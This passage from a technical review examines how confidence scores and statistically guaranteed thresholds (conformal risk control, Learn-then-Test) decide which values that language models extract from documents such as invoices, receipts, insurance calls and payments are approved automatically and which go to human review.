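The tested models are part of a larger system, which Qamar and colleagues say has "significantly higher precision", though they give no figure. Infinitus' *Guardians of healthcare calls: AI review in action* describes the system in more detail, also without error rates. Fixed rules send some calls straight to a person, for instance when a representative gave conflicting answers or the patient may have had a harmful reaction to a drug. Language models then analyze the transcript and segments of audio, and XGBoost models use their outputs to estimate whether a reviewer would correct each value. The system approves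 a call only if every model agrees. Otherwise, a person reviews either the whole call or just the doubtful values.

An AI caller can collect over 200 values on a call, so requiring agreement on every value probably sends many calls to human reviewers, as it did with pathology reports. Infinitus says reviewing only the doubtful values is about ten times faster than a full review.

The company presents automated review of every call as a way to rely less on spot checks. But it still needs to audit a sample, because the checker can't identify its own wrong approvals. The company's description doesn't mention such an audit.

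Some customers add their own check. The drug company Amgen (2025) uses Infinitus technology in a benefits assistant called Eva, and says all AI-generated responses are subject to review by trained staff. This review would protect patients from some of the checker's mistakes, but it also uses up part of the time saved.

### Newer models as checkers

GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral 7B date from 2022 to 2024, and current models would probably do better. No one appears to have published the same test with them, but two studies from 2026 examine related tasks.

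Kulkarni and colleagues, who work for two companies in this business, tested models on transcripts of 50 real benefit calls made by an AI caller. A model given the right passage had to decide whether the required information had been stated. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was correct for 93.5% of the steps in a call and got every step right in 88% of calls. GPT-4.1-mini had a higher F1 (0.990 against 0.978) but got every step right in only 80% of calls, so here too, anyone choosing by F1 would have picked the less reliable model.

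Finding the passages was much harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash located 72.7% of them correctly, but it found every passage in only two of 50 calls (4%). Larger models didn't close the gap. The scoring is strict, since an answer that is off by one turn usually counts as a miss, but a reviewer who relies on the checker to show where a value came from would often still have to search the transcript. Checking values separately also can't detect every problem with a call. In a case study in *All Required, In Order* (2026), a benefit call failed its audit because the steps came in the wrong order.

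*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether treatment notes support a bill and is designed to make wrong approvals harder. Ordinary code checks quantities and forbidden combinations, and a language model assesses the notes. To support an item, the model must quote the notes word for word. If the quotation does not appear in them, the system does not approve the item.

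They tested four models on 36 invented cases, 27 of which should not have been approved. MedGemma, a medical model, wrongly approved 14 of the 27 when working alone and five with the code and the quotation rule. Gemma 4 made no wrong approvals either way, but the safeguards reduced the number of cases it classified correctly from 35 to 28. The test is too small to give reliable error rates.

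## Experiments on where a confidence score should come from

The checkers for insurance calls were second models that judged or repeated the first model's work. Confidence scores can also come from the extraction model itself or from evidence on the page. Several experiments from 2026 compare these options.

An error reported in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, helps to show how they differ. A broadcast confirmation had an issue date of 07/21/2020, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned 08/06/2020, the date in the footer showing when someone had printed the page. The model had read the characters perfectly but picked the wrong date for the field, so a useful score would be low here.

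### Five ways to compute a score

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives each token a probability. The usual score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the value's n tokens, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). If the three parts of the footer date had probabilities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.99, the score would be 0.97. A mean can hide one doubtful digit in a long number. With nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.50, it is still 0.92. This is a reason to use the lowest token probability instead, as *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (2026) does. Both scores measure how predictable the text was to the model. On a smudged page, a model may guess a number in the expected format and give the guess a high probability.

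The cheapest source is stated confidence, where the prompt tells the model to return a number alongside each value. For the footer date, Gemini returned 0.995. In a variant, the model receives its answer in a separate call and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

Measuring agreement requires running the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If four of five runs return the same date, that date scores 0.8.

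A classifier trained on a model's hidden state needs more access to the model. The hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer computes as the model writes. Researchers grade thousands of answers right or wrong, then train a small classifier to predict the grade from these numbers. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't expose the hidden state, and some don't return token probabilities either.

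External evidence comes from outside the model. Software can check whether the print is sharp, whether a separate OCR program reads the same characters, whether the value appears where that field usually does, and whether the net amount and the tax add up to the total.

### Good calibration with almost no ranking

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared most of these sources on the same answers. A 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 answered 10,705 questions and got 81% right. Nearly all the questions came with a passage containing the answer, so the task resembled extracting a field from clean text.

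Their internal-state classifier multiplies each of 2,304 numbers from the model's last layer by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For use with closed models, they also trained text-only classifiers that take just the passage, the question and the answer as input.

The table gives each score's AUROC, calibration error, and coverage at three accuracy targets. To calculate the calibration error, Alves and Vermeersch sorted the answers into ten bands by score and averaged the gap between score and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers.

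| Source of the score | AUROC | Calibration error | Coverage at 90% | At 95% | At 97% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal-state classifier | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Text-only classifier (linear) | 0.80 | 0.23 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
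| Separate call judging the answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom two rows have the lowest calibration error. Stated confidence took only eight distinct values over all 10,705 answers, and the scores clustered near the model's overall accuracy. This keeps calibration error low, just as software that gives every record a score of 0.95 can be perfectly calibrated. But a threshold of 0.5 let through 91% of the wrong answers, and no threshold reached even 90% accuracy.

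Calibration error is also easy to repair. Platt scaling, which uses graded answers to fit a curve from old scores to new ones, cut the internal-state classifier's error from 0.22 to 0.006. The curve doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stayed at 0.88. For the same reason, rescaling can't make stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows this in four other models. Recalibration cut the error of their stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.032 or less, but its AUROC remained between 0.53 and 0.60.

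Methods with the same AUROC can also perform differently at a strict target. Token probability and the text-only classifiers tie at 0.80, and all of them automate over 70% of answers at the 90% target. At 95%, the random forest covers more than twice as many answers as the linear classifier, and both are far behind the internal-state classifier. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it averages over the whole ranking, while coverage at a strict target depends only on the answers with the highest scores.

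The better score also gives reviewers more useful work. With the internal-state classifier at the 95% target, 43% of the answers in the review queue were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. With the random forest, 24% of the queue was wrong, so reviewers would spend about three quarters of their time confirming correct answers.

Alves and Vermeersch got the AUROC of 0.80 for token probability by averaging only over the answer itself. When they averaged over everything the model wrote, including the field names, punctuation and an explanatory sentence, the AUROC fell to 0.64.

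### The threshold that missed its target

Alves and Vermeersch chose the thresholds in the table on the same answers they used to measure the results. To see how much this inflated the results, they divided the answers into ten parts, chose each threshold on nine and tested it on the tenth. The internal-state classifier still met every target. The linear text-only classifier, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly double the intended 3%.

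The difference probably comes from the number of answers each classifier accepted. At the 97% target, the linear classifier accepted 2.8% of answers, or about 300, of which at most nine could be wrong if it was to meet the target. A search through thousands of possible thresholds will tend to find one with few errors by chance. The internal-state classifier accepted about 4,100 answers at the same target, so chance had much less influence.

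This is one experiment on one small model, and about 98% of the answers come from a single dataset, SQuAD. The other 164 questions, which test common misconceptions, are too few to rank the methods. A larger model might state its confidence better than Gemma did. Alves and Vermeersch left out repeated answers because of the cost. Their employer, the consulting company Egen AI, funded the work and hasn't released the code.

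### Do larger models state their confidence better?

A model's stated confidence sometimes helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but the evidence is too thin to rely on. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 108 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-5 got 94.4% of them right, so that figure rests on only six wrong answers. The smaller GPT-5 nano scored 0.644, but GPT-4.1 nano, which is older and also small, scored 0.873, so size doesn't explain the pattern. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) tested whether models' stated confidence carries information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were among those that failed.

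The wording of the prompt changes the scores too. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. Another prompt offered one point for a correct answer, deducted two for a wrong one and let the model skip the question. Models skipped 26.8% of the questions on which they had put their confidence at 90 or higher. The correlation between the numerical scores and a five-level verbal scale, from "certain" to "no idea", was only 0.13. In a data-entry system, rewording the prompt in these ways would change which records go to review, even if the extracted values stayed the same.

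On business documents, Jin and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.74 for the stated confidence of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Buyers of extraction software often see only a final score and can't tell how the vendor produced it. LlamaIndex's *Metadata Extensions*, documentation for one such product, warns that a score of 0.8 doesn't always mean an 80% chance of being correct, and tells customers to recheck their threshold when the version or the kind of document changes.

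### Internal-state classifiers on unfamiliar documents

The internal state did best in the main comparison, and it also did well on résumés. In *Embedding Confidence to Enhance Trust in AI Document Entity Extraction*, MacDonald, Khosravi and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model judge whether a job title was correct. In a test where 5% of the titles were wrong, the model's true-or-false answers accepted 87% of the wrong ones. Their precision was 95.4%, compared with 95% for approving everything. Their F1 score was still 0.951, which again shows that F1 can be high for a checker that approves nearly everything. A classifier using the same model's hidden state rejected 98.8% of the wrong titles and accepted 95.2% of the right ones.

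Those wrong titles were artificial, though. MacDonald and colleagues made them by pairing résumés with titles that didn't appear in them, or with no title at all. Mistakes like the footer date, where the value is on the page but belongs to another field, are harder to spot.

*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) used real extraction errors and a method that works with closed models, whose hidden states aren't available. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values. A small open model then received the page and the values and marked where each value appeared, and a classifier used the small model's hidden state to predict whether each value was correct. On familiar kinds of business document, the classifier's AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.730 for the small model's token probabilities alone.

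On shareholder notices, a printed form absent from the training data, the same classifier scored 0.543, close to chance, compared with 0.795 on filings by foreign agents. Training the small model to locate values and adding an OCR check raised its score on the notices only to 0.611. With these additions and a threshold of 0.90, 94.5% of the accepted values were correct on familiar documents, but only 82% on the notices. Since 77% of all values on the notices were correct, the threshold removed few of the errors, and the operator could not have known this from the scores.

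Harikrishnan and colleagues also scored whether the small model had marked the right place on the page. On the new forms, this score worked better without the hidden state. For the notices, its AUROC was 0.778 with token probabilities and the OCR check, but 0.598 with token probabilities and the hidden state. The hidden state still contained the information, but no longer in the pattern the classifier had learned. Labelling about 120 fields from the new documents and training the classifier a little further raised the AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the filings. These gains in the location score don't show that 120 labels would fix the score for the value.

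Alves and Vermeersch found a milder version of the same problem on six other question-answering datasets. Their classifier's average AUROC was 0.82, but its coverage at the 95% target fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even with a new threshold chosen on the new data. Coverage fell partly because the language model answered only 65% of these questions correctly. No other score in their comparison reached more than 0.4% coverage.

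### Why repeated answers miss systematic errors

Agreement reveals errors that change from one run to the next. If a digit is half legible and the model reads it as a 3 in some runs and an 8 in others, the disagreement sends the value to review. Agreement may miss the footer date error, because that date is printed clearly and looks like an issue date. A model that picks it once may well pick it in all five runs, which would give the wrong date an agreement of 1.0.

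Jin and colleagues ran each document five times and used agreement between the runs as the confidence score. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.73, no better overall than stated confidence from a single run. They attribute this to the many systematic errors in document extraction. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) summarises an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025) that took 15 samples per question and separated errors where the answers differed from errors where all the samples gave the same wrong answer. A score based on the variation among answers had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting the first kind and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for the second.

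More repetition doesn't solve this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined GPT-4.1's answers to very hard science questions, using runs that several people had done separately. The model was confidently wrong in every person's runs on 28% of the questions. The questions were multiple choice, and some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain answer letters, so the share would probably be different for document fields.

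Ghosh and colleagues found agreement much more useful. On 842 questions, it had about twice the resolution of stated confidence (resolution measures how far a score separates answers into groups with different accuracy), but also about twice the calibration error. Their questions tested recall of facts and mathematics. A model that doesn't know a fact may guess differently each time, whereas a model reading a form may pick the same wrong date each time because that date is always on the page. This may explain why the two studies disagree, and it suggests that agreement is a poor choice for document work in particular.

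A second model from another company is a better check, provided it makes different mistakes from the first. Qwen returned the correct date for the broadcast confirmation. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models often give the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often. The second model could therefore become less useful as both improve.

### Evidence from the page at OCBC

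Jin and colleagues combined 34 measurements into one score, in three groups:

- Perception covers legibility, including the sharpness and contrast of the print, the height of the letters, easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and how closely the extracted value matches the OCR reading. It also includes the model's stated confidence.
- Layout covers position. The software measures how far the value is from the nearest label, finds the 50 past documents whose text is arranged most similarly, and calculates how likely that position is for the field.
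- Validation covers the content, such as whether a date is valid, whether the amounts add up, and whether a second model returned the same value.

A model made of decision trees learned from graded examples how to turn these into a probability that the value is correct. A statistical procedure then set the threshold to keep errors among the approved values within a chosen limit. The footer date scored 0.083, mainly because issue dates rarely appear at the bottom of a page, while the correct date scored 0.943.

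They tested the system on 500 real invoices, 200 synthetic invoices and 200 advertising order forms, all from public collections. The system's AUROC was at least 0.91 throughout, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for the models' own signals. The next table shows the percentage of fields that could be approved within each error limit. "Own signals" is the best result from stated confidence or agreement with either model, and "combined score" includes choosing between the two models' values when they differ.

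| Documents | Score | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real invoices | Own signals | 0.3 | 1.6 | 12.2 |
| Real invoices | Combined score | 28.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| Synthetic invoices | Own signals | 1.4 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| Synthetic invoices | Combined score | 68.4 | 72.3 | 81.6 |
| Advertising orders | Own signals | 1.5 | 2.9 | 10.4 |
| Advertising orders | Combined score | 41.3 | 70.8 | 83.8 |

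Layout accounted for about half of the score's decisions and perception for about two fifths. The arithmetic and format rules added little, partly because these documents had no account numbers with check digits. Layout is also the group most exposed to drift, because there are no similar documents to compare a new supplier's template with. Jin and colleagues expect documents with a new template to go to review, and the template to become familiar after a few have arrived.

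Extraction was poor, with only 52 to 64% of values correct, and this limits coverage. Qwen extracted 60.2% of values correctly on the synthetic invoices. If 90% of approved values must be correct, no score can approve more than 60.2 ÷ 0.9, or 66.9%, of all values. The combined score with Qwen alone approved 66.3%, almost the maximum, so better extraction would raise coverage on those invoices much more than a better score would. The same division can be used to check any published figure, because the accuracy of the approved values cannot exceed the overall accuracy divided by the coverage unless the system also corrects some values.

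Some of the errors may come from the test rather than the models. For example, to use one list of fields for all three collections, Jin and colleagues counted the first day of an advertising campaign as the "issue date" of an order form. If a mismatch like that repeatedly makes one kind of value wrong, a scoring method can easily learn to reject it. The AUROC of 0.99 or more on the synthetic invoices may therefore be hard to repeat on documents with less regular errors.

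### Is a 10% error rate acceptable for payments?

An error limit of 5% or 10% is too high for most payment fields. Jin and colleagues call a single wrongly approved value a "critical" financial and compliance error. At the 10% limit, a bank with 1,000 fields from real invoices would approve 494 of them, and up to 49 of those could be wrong. At 5%, it would approve 281, and up to 14 could be wrong. Jin and colleagues give no results for limits of 1% or 2%.

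With the earlier example costs, approving a group of values is cheaper than reviewing it only if fewer than 4% of them are wrong, so approval can cost more than review even at the 5% setting. A group with 10% errors is worth approving only if an error costs less than 12.5 times as much as a review, which could be true for a supplier's email address but is unlikely for an amount to be paid.

The measured error rates may also be too low for dates. To match dates in many formats, Jin and colleagues counted two as the same if they had at least two numbers in common. As they describe the rule, 06/07/2020 and 06/08/2020 match, because both contain a 6 and 2020. Those dates are a day or a month apart, depending on the country, and a payment made on the wrong one could be late even though the test counted the reading as correct.

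## An experiment on guaranteeing the error rate of approved fields

An organisation that auto-approves fields may want to promise that at most a share α of them is wrong. It can't justify that promise just by choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on a sample, because the sample's error rate may have been low by chance. The text-only classifier in the Egen AI experiment made nearly twice as many errors as its threshold was meant to allow. Statisticians have developed stricter rules, and an experiment on shop receipts measured how much an organisation can still auto-approve when it follows them.

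### The add-one rule

A common rule adds one imaginary error to the sample. The organisation takes a gold-standard sample and picks the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + wrong fields scoring t or more) ÷ (1 + all fields scoring t or more) ≤ α.

If no threshold qualifies, every field goes to review. The extra 1 stands for the next field to arrive, counted as if it were approved and wrong. The example below applies the rule to 12 invented fields with a limit of 20%.

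| Score | Reading | Fields at or above | Wrong | Plain error rate | Add-one rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | correct | 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.97 | correct | 2 | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.95 | correct | 3 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.93 | correct | 4 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.88 | correct | 6 | 1 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.85 | correct | 7 | 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 0.80 | correct | 8 | 1 | 13% | 22% |
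| 0.76 | correct | 9 | 1 | 11% | 20% |
| 0.70 | correct | 10 | 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.62 | wrong | 11 | 2 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 12 | 3 | 25% | 31% |

The rule sets the threshold at 0.70. Using the plain error rate, the organisation would have chosen 0.62 and approved a second wrong field. The rule also requires a minimum number of sample fields at or above the threshold. At a 10% error limit, the minimum is nine if all of them are correct and 19 if one is wrong. At a 1% limit, it is 99 even with no errors.

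The add-one rate falls, rises, falls and rises again, which is a problem for the theory behind the rule. The rule is a case of conformal risk control, which sets a threshold to keep the expected loss within a limit for any model. The standard proof requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, but selective risk can increase. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the method can then fail arbitrarily badly.

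It fails when a score carries no information. Suppose half of all fields are wrong whatever their score, and the limit is 10%. The rule nearly always approves nothing. But in about one sample in 500, the nine top-scoring fields all happen to be correct, so the organisation gets a threshold, and half of the fields it then approves are wrong. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) states a guarantee on the error rate among approved items that holds for any score. Its rule is slightly stricter, without the 1 in the denominator, but the same example contradicts the guarantee when the ten top-scoring fields all happen to be correct.

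The problem is small when the score ranks fields well. Angelopoulos proves that a closely related rule exceeds its limit by at most an amount that depends on how far the threshold moves when one item is removed from the sample. In a test with 1,000 photographs, that amount was an estimated 0.6 percentage points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the possible excess shrinks as the sample grows and rises only slowly with the number of candidate thresholds.

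### 13,859 fields from 800 receipts

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested the add-one rule and several stricter ones on a public collection of receipts. OCR software read each receipt, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 filled in the fields from the resulting text. Automatic marking judged only 49.0% of the fields correct.

At a 10% error limit, the system could approve at most 54% of the receipt fields (0.49 ÷ 0.9), whatever score it used. This is the same calculation as for OCBC's invoices. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) expresses the same limit as the minimum share of fields that need review, (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α), where μ is the error rate before any threshold and α is the error limit. For the receipts, this minimum is about 46%.

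Gurram's confidence scores combined up to five signals:

- the model's stated confidence
- agreement between three runs
- whether software could find the value on the receipt
- how well the place where it found the value matched
- whether a separate language model judged that the surrounding text supported the value

If a value matched several places equally well, the software divided the match score by the number of places. For example, when a bare "2" appears eight times on a receipt, a match is weak evidence that the model read the right one.

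Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, each time using one half to set the threshold and the other to measure the result. All fields from one receipt stayed in the same half.

### Three ways the promise failed

The add-one rule treats each field as independent evidence, but errors on the same receipt tend to occur together. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of an estimated error rate. Dividing the number of fields by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent fields. For documents with m fields each, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document. The receipts had about 17 fields each, so a correlation of only 0.06 would give a design effect of about 2.

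Gurram estimated design effects of 1.84 to 2.45 on the receipts and two collections of forms. A sample of 1,000 fields therefore gave about as much information as 410 to 540 independent ones. In an earlier set of 6,901 fields from the same receipt collection, the error rate among approved fields averaged 10.5%, slightly above the 10% limit. Clustering mainly made the results vary more from split to split. The harm was greater when Gurram set separate thresholds for many small groups of fields. The average error rate was then 12.2%, and 78% of the splits exceeded the limit.

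Using the same fields to train the score and to set the threshold did more harm. A flexible model learns some chance patterns in its training fields, so its scores separate right from wrong better on those fields than on new ones, and a threshold chosen on the training fields is too low. With a score built from decision trees, coverage was high at 41.6%, but the error rate was 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of the splits. With a simple five-signal formula, the error rate was only 10.5%, so a team that starts with a simple score may not notice the mistake until it switches to a more flexible one.

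The guarantee can also become impossible when too many fields have the same score. Gurram discovered this by accident, when a software fault set the language model's judgement to zero for every field. The number of distinct scores in the sample fell from 1,702 to 257, and 221 fields shared one of the top scores. A threshold has to accept all tied fields or none. The smallest group any threshold could approve had 245 fields, of which 11.4% were wrong, so no threshold could meet a 10% limit. Setting the model's judgement to zero in the undamaged earlier data cut coverage under a strict test from 3.0% to 0.1%.

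Ties like these are common with stated confidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, used only 13 different values on the receipts. They can also mislead anyone checking the results. Gurram measured an error rate of 4.6% in the top 1% of the sorted fields, but only because the sorting happened to put correct fields first among the ties. With all the tied fields included, the rate was 7.1%.

### Why an average isn't enough

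The simplest remedy is to divide the sample again, train the score on one part and set the threshold on the other. On all 13,859 fields, this approved 31.8% with an average error rate of 9.6%. But the error rate still exceeded 10% in 19 of the 40 splits. An organisation sets its threshold from only one sample, so its chance of keeping the error rate within 10% would be only slightly better than even.

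This also happens with data other than receipts and with data that isn't clustered. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Li (2026) tested models that choose the purpose of a short user request from a list. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 requests each and, for each sample, chose the lowest threshold that met an accuracy target. Wherever the target was hard enough to matter, 39 to 53% of these thresholds missed it on the full set of requests. When a rule aims exactly at the error limit, the true error rate exceeds that limit about half the time by chance.

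### Learn-then-Test

A threshold that keeps its promise more reliably needs a safety margin, and Learn-then-Test calculates one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to disprove, namely that its error rate is above α. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at which fields are correct.
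2. For each one, count the fields it would approve in the sample, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly α. This is the lower tail of a binomial distribution.
4. Accept the threshold if that chance is small enough, and use the accepted threshold that approves the most fields.

Suppose a threshold approves 100 sample fields, the error-rate limit is 10%, and the organisation accepts a 10% risk, δ, of choosing a bad threshold. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of five or fewer errors would be 5.8%, and the chance of six or fewer would be 11.7%. Only the first is below δ, so the threshold passes with at most five errors, whereas the add-one rule would have allowed nine.

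Each extra threshold tested is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck, so the procedure has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by that number. With 15 candidates, a bad threshold's chance of passing its test has to be below 0.67%, and the threshold in the example could have at most two errors and still pass. Fixed-sequence testing instead uses the full δ for each test. It starts at the highest threshold, works downwards and stops at the first failure. It can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. Its weakness is that a very high threshold may approve too few fields to pass. Even with no errors, the example limits require at least 22 fields.

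In Brom and Li's tests, thresholds set with Learn-then-Test missed the accuracy target in at most 3.2% of samples. These thresholds also reduced the number of requests the models decided by themselves, by an amount that depended heavily on the confidence score. At a 99% accuracy target, that number fell from 953 to 851 of every 1,000 for one model trained on similar requests, and from 848 to 338 for a commercial model called Jev. OCBC also used Learn-then-Test to set its approval limits for financial documents, as Jin and colleagues describe.

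Gurram divided the receipt fields into three groups by how well the page supported each value, and tried 15 candidate thresholds in each group. Gurram assigned half of δ to a refinement of the Bonferroni correction and half to a fixed sequence. Coverage was 17.1% and the error rate was 6.8%. The error rate exceeded the limit in one split in 40.

### Counting receipts instead of fields

The binomial calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't. One correction is to divide the number of fields by the design effect before testing. With a design effect of 2, the 100 fields in the example count as 50, and the test allows one error in 50 instead of five in 100. For the receipts, this lowered coverage to 14.0% and the error rate to 5.1%. The correction is approximate because the design effect is an estimate.

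The most cautious version treats each receipt as one observation. It calculates the share of approved fields that are wrong on each receipt, then tests whether the average share is within the limit. This matches how the data arise, but 800 receipts provide far less evidence than 13,859 fields, and coverage fell to 6.0%.

| Method | Fields approved | Wrong among approved | Splits above 10% | Promise |
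| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add-one rule, separate data | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 of 40 | At most 10% wrong, averaged over many samples |
| Learn-then-Test on fields | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 | 90% chance that at most 10% of a group is wrong, if errors are independent |
| The same, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 of 40 | As above, with an approximate allowance for clustering |
| Learn-then-Test on receipts | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 | 90% chance that the average error rate per receipt in a group is at most 10%, if receipts are independent |

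The 2.0% error rate in the last row looks better than it is because it counts the 19 of 40 splits where the method approved nothing as having no errors. In the splits where it did approve something, the error rate was 3.8%. Gurram also fitted the score for the last three rows on the same receipts used for the tests. This leaks very little data into the tests because the score is so simple, but keeping the data fully separate leaves fewer receipts for the test, and coverage on receipts drops to 0.6%.

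Limiting the average error rate per receipt is also different from limiting the error rate across all approved fields, which is what the organisation set out to do. Suppose 90 receipts each have one approved field, which is correct, and ten receipts each have 20 approved fields, half of them wrong. The average error rate per receipt is 5%, but 100 of the 290 approved fields are wrong, or 34%.

The stricter guarantee explains only part of the fall from 31.8% to 17.1%, because the first row uses the decision-tree score and the others use the simple formula. With the simple formula and the same three groups, the add-one rule approved 21.2%. Switching from a guarantee that holds on average to one with a 90% chance of holding therefore reduced coverage by about four percentage points, and the rest of the fall came from the simple formula being a weaker score. Gurram didn't publish a Learn-then-Test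 result for the decision-tree score.

How much a guarantee reduces approvals also depends on the documents and the model. On a collection of forms where 67.6% of fields were correct, Learn-then-Test approved 28.0% of fields. When Claude Haiku 4.5 or the open model Qwen2.5-14B read the receipts, Learn-then-Test approved at most 0.5%, while the add-one rule approved about 15 to 17% and kept its average error rate below 10%. At a 5% limit, Learn-then-Test approved 4.7% of the fields Sonnet read.

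Even in the strictest row, the guarantee does not apply to any individual field. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which applies a similar binomial bound to image classification, states that its guarantee covers the error rate in a population, not individual images.

### What people found among the approved fields

All these error rates come from automatic marking, which compares each value with a stored answer. To check this marking, three people independently judged 149 fields that a version of the add-one method had approved. They found two wrong, an error rate of 1.3% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 4.8%), which is below the 10% limit.

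Gurram attributes the gap to automatic marking that was too strict. People judged 21% of the receipt values marked wrong to be correct, and they found no wrong value that had been marked correct. But 21% is too small to explain the whole gap by itself. Automatic marking put the error rate among approved fields at 9.7%, and removing a fifth of those errors would leave nearly 8%, or 11 to 12 wrong fields in a sample of 149.

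The likely explanation is that the wrongly flagged fields were concentrated among the approved ones. If 21% of all flagged errors were really correct, nearly 1,500 of the 13,859 fields were wrongly flagged. A good score ranks correct values high even when they are marked as errors, so many of these fields would be approved. Only about 440 approved fields would be flagged as errors at that coverage, so wrongly flagged values could easily account for most of them.

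If so, the threshold was much stricter than necessary, and accurate labels would have let the organisation approve more fields at the same error limit. The guarantee still holds when marking is too strict, although reviewers' time is wasted. It would fail unnoticed if marking were too lenient, because every test in the table would still pass. Having people re-mark a few hundred fields before setting a threshold would reveal either problem. This check matters most for free text. On the forms, two automatic marking methods agreed little more than chance would predict, so a guarantee based on either would be weak evidence that the values were right.

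### When the documents change

Every method in the table assumes that future documents come from the same mix as the sample. If a new supplier's receipts arrive, the guarantee no longer holds, however many fields the organisation tested. Brom and Li set thresholds on English requests for a 95% accuracy target and found that Jev met it in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another and found that 14 of 16 broke their limit. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error didn't help in those cases, because the models were wrong too often on the new data. A monitor that received the correct answer for every item classified none of the 16 as safe.

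If the organisation knows exactly how the mix has changed, it can give more weight to the sample fields that resemble the new documents. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes a guarantee for that case. Usually nobody knows, and *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that no method can then guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how fast it changes. The proof uses two situations with identical past data. Every item approved today is right in one and wrong in the other, but any method would make the same decision in both.

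Deng's own method makes the assumption explicit. It was designed for approving payments, where an error is a fraud that gets through. Staff check a random sample of payments, and the organisation declares the most that the error rate could rise per day. A threshold is allowed only if

upper bound on the error rate in the checks + daily allowance × average age of the checks in days ≤ limit.

In one example, staff had checked 6,643 payments and found 85 frauds, an error rate of 1.3%. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, just below the 2% limit. The checks were 15 days old on average, so the threshold would have failed if even 0.007 percentage points had been added to the bound for each day of age.

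On a public set of online payments with simulated checks, the method approved 84.4% of payments with an allowance of zero, 53.0% with an allowance of 0.02 percentage points a day, and 5.4% with 0.05. Past data were too sparse to indicate the right allowance, so someone has to choose it. Choosing one that is too low is dangerous. In simulations where the declared allowance was half the true one, the method allowed an unsafe threshold up to 61% of the time, compared with about 4% when the allowance was right.

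More checking can increase the total workload, because the same staff do the checks and handle the review queue. In Deng's simulation, people had to look at 27.0% of all payments when 5% were checked. Checking 10% reduced that to 23.2%, because the extra evidence justified more approvals, but checking 30% raised it to 37.6%.

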